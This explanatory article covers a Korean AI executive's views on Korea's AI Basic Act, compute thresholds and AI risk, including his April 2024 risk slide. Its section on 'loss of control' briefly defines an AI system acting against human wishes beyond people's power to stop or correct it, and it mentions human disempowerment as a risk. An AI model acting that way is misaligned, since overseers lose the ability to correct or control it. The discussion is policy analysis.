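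## What did Ha argue about AI law and AI risk?

Ha supported a general AI law for Korea, but in 2024 he considered laws to promote the industry and teach people to use AI more urgent. In a lecture, he listed the dangers of AI and concluded that the greatest threat was having no competitive AI at all. There is almost no record of his views on the most extreme risks, including human extinction.

### Two statements on legislation

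On 31 July 2024, Ha spoke at a National Assembly seminar on enacting a basic AI law. The hosts included lawmakers from both main parties. Ha appeared as a Naver Cloud executive, though he was probably still a member of the Digital Platform Government Committee. According to The Asia Business Daily, he called for a basic law and wanted the Assembly to prepare it carefully, taking changes in the technology into account. He expected that to take a long time, so he proposed that the Assembly pursue an industry promotion act and an AI literacy act separately and quickly.

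The newspaper also reports that Ha urged the Assembly to pass an "AI Industry Promotion and Trust-based Foundation Establishment Act". That title covers trust as well as promotion, and closely resembles the full name of the general law that the Assembly eventually passed. Ha's fast track may therefore have been broader than the phrase "promotion act" suggests.

Three weeks later, in the MLex interview, Ha recommended that the government and parliament first pass lower-level laws on promotion and education. Yoo reports that he preferred this to spending time and energy on an all-encompassing basic law.

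Ha wanted the same two laws on both occasions, but in July he wanted work on the basic law to continue alongside them, while in August he wanted it to wait. This is a change of emphasis rather than a reversal, since "first" leaves room for a basic law later. The August wording is also Yoo's paraphrase, and a guest at a seminar on enacting a basic law has an obvious reason to begin by supporting one.

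In the interview, Ha also warned against modelling Korea's rules on the European Union's AI Act. He accepted that other countries would treat it as a benchmark, but said Korea's social, historical, political, legal and cultural situation was "completely different". Yoo's article gives no example of a European provision that Ha thought would work badly in Korea.

Putting promotion first was a common view. Jeong (2023), in *The threat from AI is real*, quotes lawyers at Shin & Kim who said in June of that year that the government was trying to foster the industry first. The lawyers described a general fear that AI laws might threaten the country's "AI sovereignty".

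No source shows Ha testifying at an Assembly hearing before 2025. The July seminar was not a committee hearing, and The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024) does not name him among the experts who appeared that September. Bae Kyung-hoon of LG, who did appear, suggested that the Assembly adopt a minimal set of standards and amend them as public discussion continued. This would have addressed Ha's concern about delay without splitting up the law. Yoo Seung-ik of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy argued that the law would also need effective enforcement.

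### How far the AI Basic Act matched

The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, less than five months after Ha had predicted a long wait. Ahn Cheol-soo, a lawmaker who had sponsored an early bill, blamed the earlier delay on political disputes over broadcasting, which the committee handling the AI bill also oversaw. In Asia Economy's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026), he said Korea could otherwise have legislated before the EU. If Ahn is right, these disputes delayed the law more than the difficulty of regulating a changing technology did.

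The Act merged 19 bills. According to the summary in the OECD's policy database, it does three kinds of work:

- **Strategy.** It provides for a national AI master plan, the National AI Committee and an AI Safety Institute.
- **Promotion.** It supports research, data infrastructure, industrial clusters, small companies and start-ups.
- **Regulation.** It places transparency, safety and accountability duties on high-risk and generative AI.

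The AI Basic Act included most of the measures Ha wanted for promoting AI, but it was the kind of comprehensive law he had advised the Assembly in August not to put first. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that when disagreements remained over the law's scope and over copyright, the science ministry replied that follow-up legislation could come later, which was the reverse of the order Ha had recommended. The OECD summary does not mention AI literacy. A separate Digital Inclusion Act, meant to help people with limited digital skills use public services, partly addresses this need.

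Later criticism of the Act gives some support to Ha's separate tracks. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argue that Korea was the first country to combine AI strategy, promotion and regulation in one law. They praise the promotion measures but warn that the regulatory part could undermine them. Korean internet companies had complained much sooner. Their association published a paper, "Promotion Laws That Block Industry", five days after the vote, according to Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. No source gives Ha's own reaction to the finished Act in 2024, so these complaints can't be attributed to him.

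### The risk slide

Ha's fullest statement on risk is a single slide from his April 2024 lecture, entitled "Safety and security threats from generative AI". The slide has three columns:

| Technical limits | Deliberate misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| False output ("hallucination") | Fake news and harm to politics and public opinion | Anyone can easily train a model further |
| Biased information and content | Deception and fake social media accounts | Management and control are difficult |
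| Misalignment in planning: problems that arise while the AI solves a task | New toxic chemicals | Misuse does more damage, and a model can have a powerful influence in a particular field |
| Tampering with a model whose workings users cannot see | Links to weapons of mass destruction | People depend on AI too much |

Ha concludes below the columns that a lack of AI competitiveness is the greatest threat. The slide includes no argument for this ranking. Ha may have given one aloud, but only the slides of the lecture survive.

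The conclusion also shifts from harms that AI could do to people anywhere, which are the only harms in the columns, to a lack of competitiveness, which harms Korea in particular. The word "security" in the title makes this shift easier, because Ha saw AI as a matter of national security.

Still, Ha took safety seriously. On 27 May 2024 he told Asia Economy that even before releasing HyperCLOVA, Naver had considered it "an extremely powerful double-edged sword". Naver had set up a red team to attack its own system and find weaknesses, and was helping an international industry group, MLCommons, build safety tests. Five of the twenty research papers in Ha's slides are about safety. They present datasets on sensitive questions and social bias, and methods for finding harmful answers and leaks of personal data. Most of this work belongs in the slide's first column.

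### What Ha meant by loss of control

In AI safety research, "loss of control" usually means that an AI system acts against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct it. Ha's version was mostly about what people do with AI. If anyone can download a model and train it further, its developer can't control what it becomes. If people rely too heavily on a system, they may lose the ability to do without it or overrule it. The entry closest to the usual meaning, misalignment in planning, is in the column on technical limits.

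*NAVER's approach to AI safety*, an unsigned company post from August 2024, uses the same three categories and explains the third in more detail. It describes how open-source release makes indiscriminate use hard to monitor, and how people might hand too much power or decision-making to a highly intelligent AI. Ha headed the Future AI Center, whose safety work the post describes, so the post is a reasonable guide to his meaning, though his role doesn't prove that he wrote it.

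The concern about retraining is in tension with Ha's later reply to fears of a domestic monopoly, because the open-source release he expected would let anyone retrain the models. He did not explain in either the slide or the reply how he would have weighed that risk against the benefits.

Naver went further than the slide in June 2024, when it published a safety framework covering two main risks, misuse and what its English announcement calls "severe disempowerment of the human species". The company would assess its most capable systems every three months, and again if their capabilities grew more than sixfold. It would withhold any system that needed extensive safety measures until it had reduced the risks enough. The announcement does not name Ha, though the subject fell within his job.

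### Compute thresholds and foreign regulation

The slide after the one on risk covers foreign AI regulation and includes the plea "Let's think about the truth behind the regulation! Please!" Its only evidence is two thresholds, 10^25 FLOPs in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. FLOPs here are floating-point operations, the calculations used to train a model. The EU's law presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk, so the model faces extra duties. The American order required developers to report to the government on models above its threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

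A common rule of thumb shows what the tenfold gap means in practice:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the model. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released three months after the lecture, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

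6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the European threshold but 38% of the American one. The American model would therefore have been subject to extra duties in Europe but exempt from the reporting rule in the United States.

Ha did not write down what he thought the "truth" was, but he probably suspected that governments draw such lines to suit their own industries. His slide on geopolitics, just before the two on risk and regulation, supports this reading. It lists American chip controls and the proposed TikTok ban alongside "cooperation and competition" over AI safety standards. Elsewhere in the lecture, Ha wrote that Naver had run a dedicated safety team since before the worldwide "AI safety barrier", a phrase that makes safety rules sound like an obstacle to trade.

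The compute thresholds alone are poor evidence that large American companies wanted rules to keep Naver out. Regulators had an ordinary reason to use compute, which a developer can estimate before anyone knows what a model can do. The thresholds also exempted companies that were behind the leaders. A model with 204 billion parameters, the size Ha's slides give for HyperCLOVA, would need about 8.2 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU's threshold. A high threshold would have been a strange way to keep Naver out, at least until Naver caught up.

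The amount of computation used to build a model is only loosely related to the harm it can do, which is a stronger objection to compute thresholds than the motives behind them. Korea's own Act also has a compute threshold. Kim and Omaar consider it an administrative burden that adds little real accountability. Choi Dae-seon, who runs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued at a seminar in October 2026 that the Act's categories, including the one based on compute, were not enough to manage the risks of the most advanced models. Seo Hyo-bin's report on the seminar includes no response from Ha.

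### Extinction, the pause letter and the safety summits

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Ha chaired a panel that discussed the idea in Seoul that May, and Asia Economy (2023) reports that the panellists opposed it. Bae Soon-min of KT thought that no single country could halt a worldwide effort and that it was better to deal with problems while "driving the car". Kim Kwang-seop of Kakao Brain doubted that a pause by a few companies would have much effect. Kim Young-jun of SK Telecom said that just reaching an agreement might take six months. The report does not give Ha's own view.

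No statement by Ha on extinction has been found either. His slide mentions weapons of mass destruction but not extinction. Later that May, more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" (Goudarzi, 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). In the same month as Ha's lecture, *AI Unaware of Its Thought Process...Unpredictable Risks*, in the Korean outlet Asia Economy, covered warnings about extinction, AI weapons and loss of control.

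Ha said more about the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, but mainly about being invited. According to Asia Economy's *Naver and Samsung to Attend UK AI Summit with Government Next Month*, he wrote on Facebook that he would attend "representing the Republic of Korea and Naver". The Korean government was sending its science minister, so Ha somewhat overstated his role by saying he represented the country. In Daum's *Naver to attend AI Safety Summit in UK this week*, he called the invitation recognition of Naver's technology and ethical capabilities.

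Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, spoke for the company at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. He argued that safer AI required a variety of models that respect each region's culture, according to Asia Economy's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. This was close to Ha's case for sovereign AI, but no comment by Ha on the summit has been found. Ha's interview six days later was largely about safety but does not mention the summit.

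Ha's personal opinion of the AI Safety Institute is unknown. At the July 2024 seminar, a science ministry official, Nam Cheol-gi, called the institute the most important consideration in drafting the basic law and said it would provide technical support instead of regulating. Ha spoke at the same event, but the coverage reports no remark from him about the institute. In January 2025 the institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, planned to build a risk management system with Naver, LG and Kakao, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*, so Naver was evidently willing to work with the institute.

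These gaps do not show that Ha dismissed extreme risks. Journalists mostly asked him about Naver and industrial policy, and press coverage may omit much of what he wrote on social media.

### Should competitiveness come before safety?

The main problem with Ha's ranking is that competitiveness does little to prevent most of the harms on his slide. A strong Korean model would not stop someone from using a foreign one to design a toxic chemical, and it would give people another powerful model to misuse. An attack with a weapon of mass destruction also cannot be undone, whereas a country that falls behind in a market can spend money to catch up.

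Asia Economy's *'AI 4 Great Kings' Professor Bengio* reports a November 2024 speech in Seoul by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He argued that developers must consider safety from the design stage, because technology without safety measures could lead to disaster. If Bengio is right, a country cannot safely catch up first and add protections later. If every country behind the leaders sees falling further behind as the greatest threat, each gives the others a reason to hurry.

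Ha's 2024 statements contain no direct reply to this, but he came close to one on 1 October 2026, as vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, at the committee's seminar on calls by American AI companies to slow development. According to Park Jong-jin's *국가AI전략위 "AI 속도조절 없다"* (2026), Ha accepted that AI had become more dangerous but said the important thing was to find a way for Korea to become a leading country with strong capabilities. He called "safe frontier AI capability" essential. According to ZDNet Korea's report on the same seminar, he also wanted Korea to build its development and safety capabilities together.

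This position is more balanced than the slide's, and it answers part of the objection. Korea was well behind the leaders in 2024, so the world would have been little safer if Korea alone had slowed down. A country with its own AI engineers and chips is also better placed to test foreign models than one that must trust their developers. But the need to test foreign models does not show that Korea must train its own.
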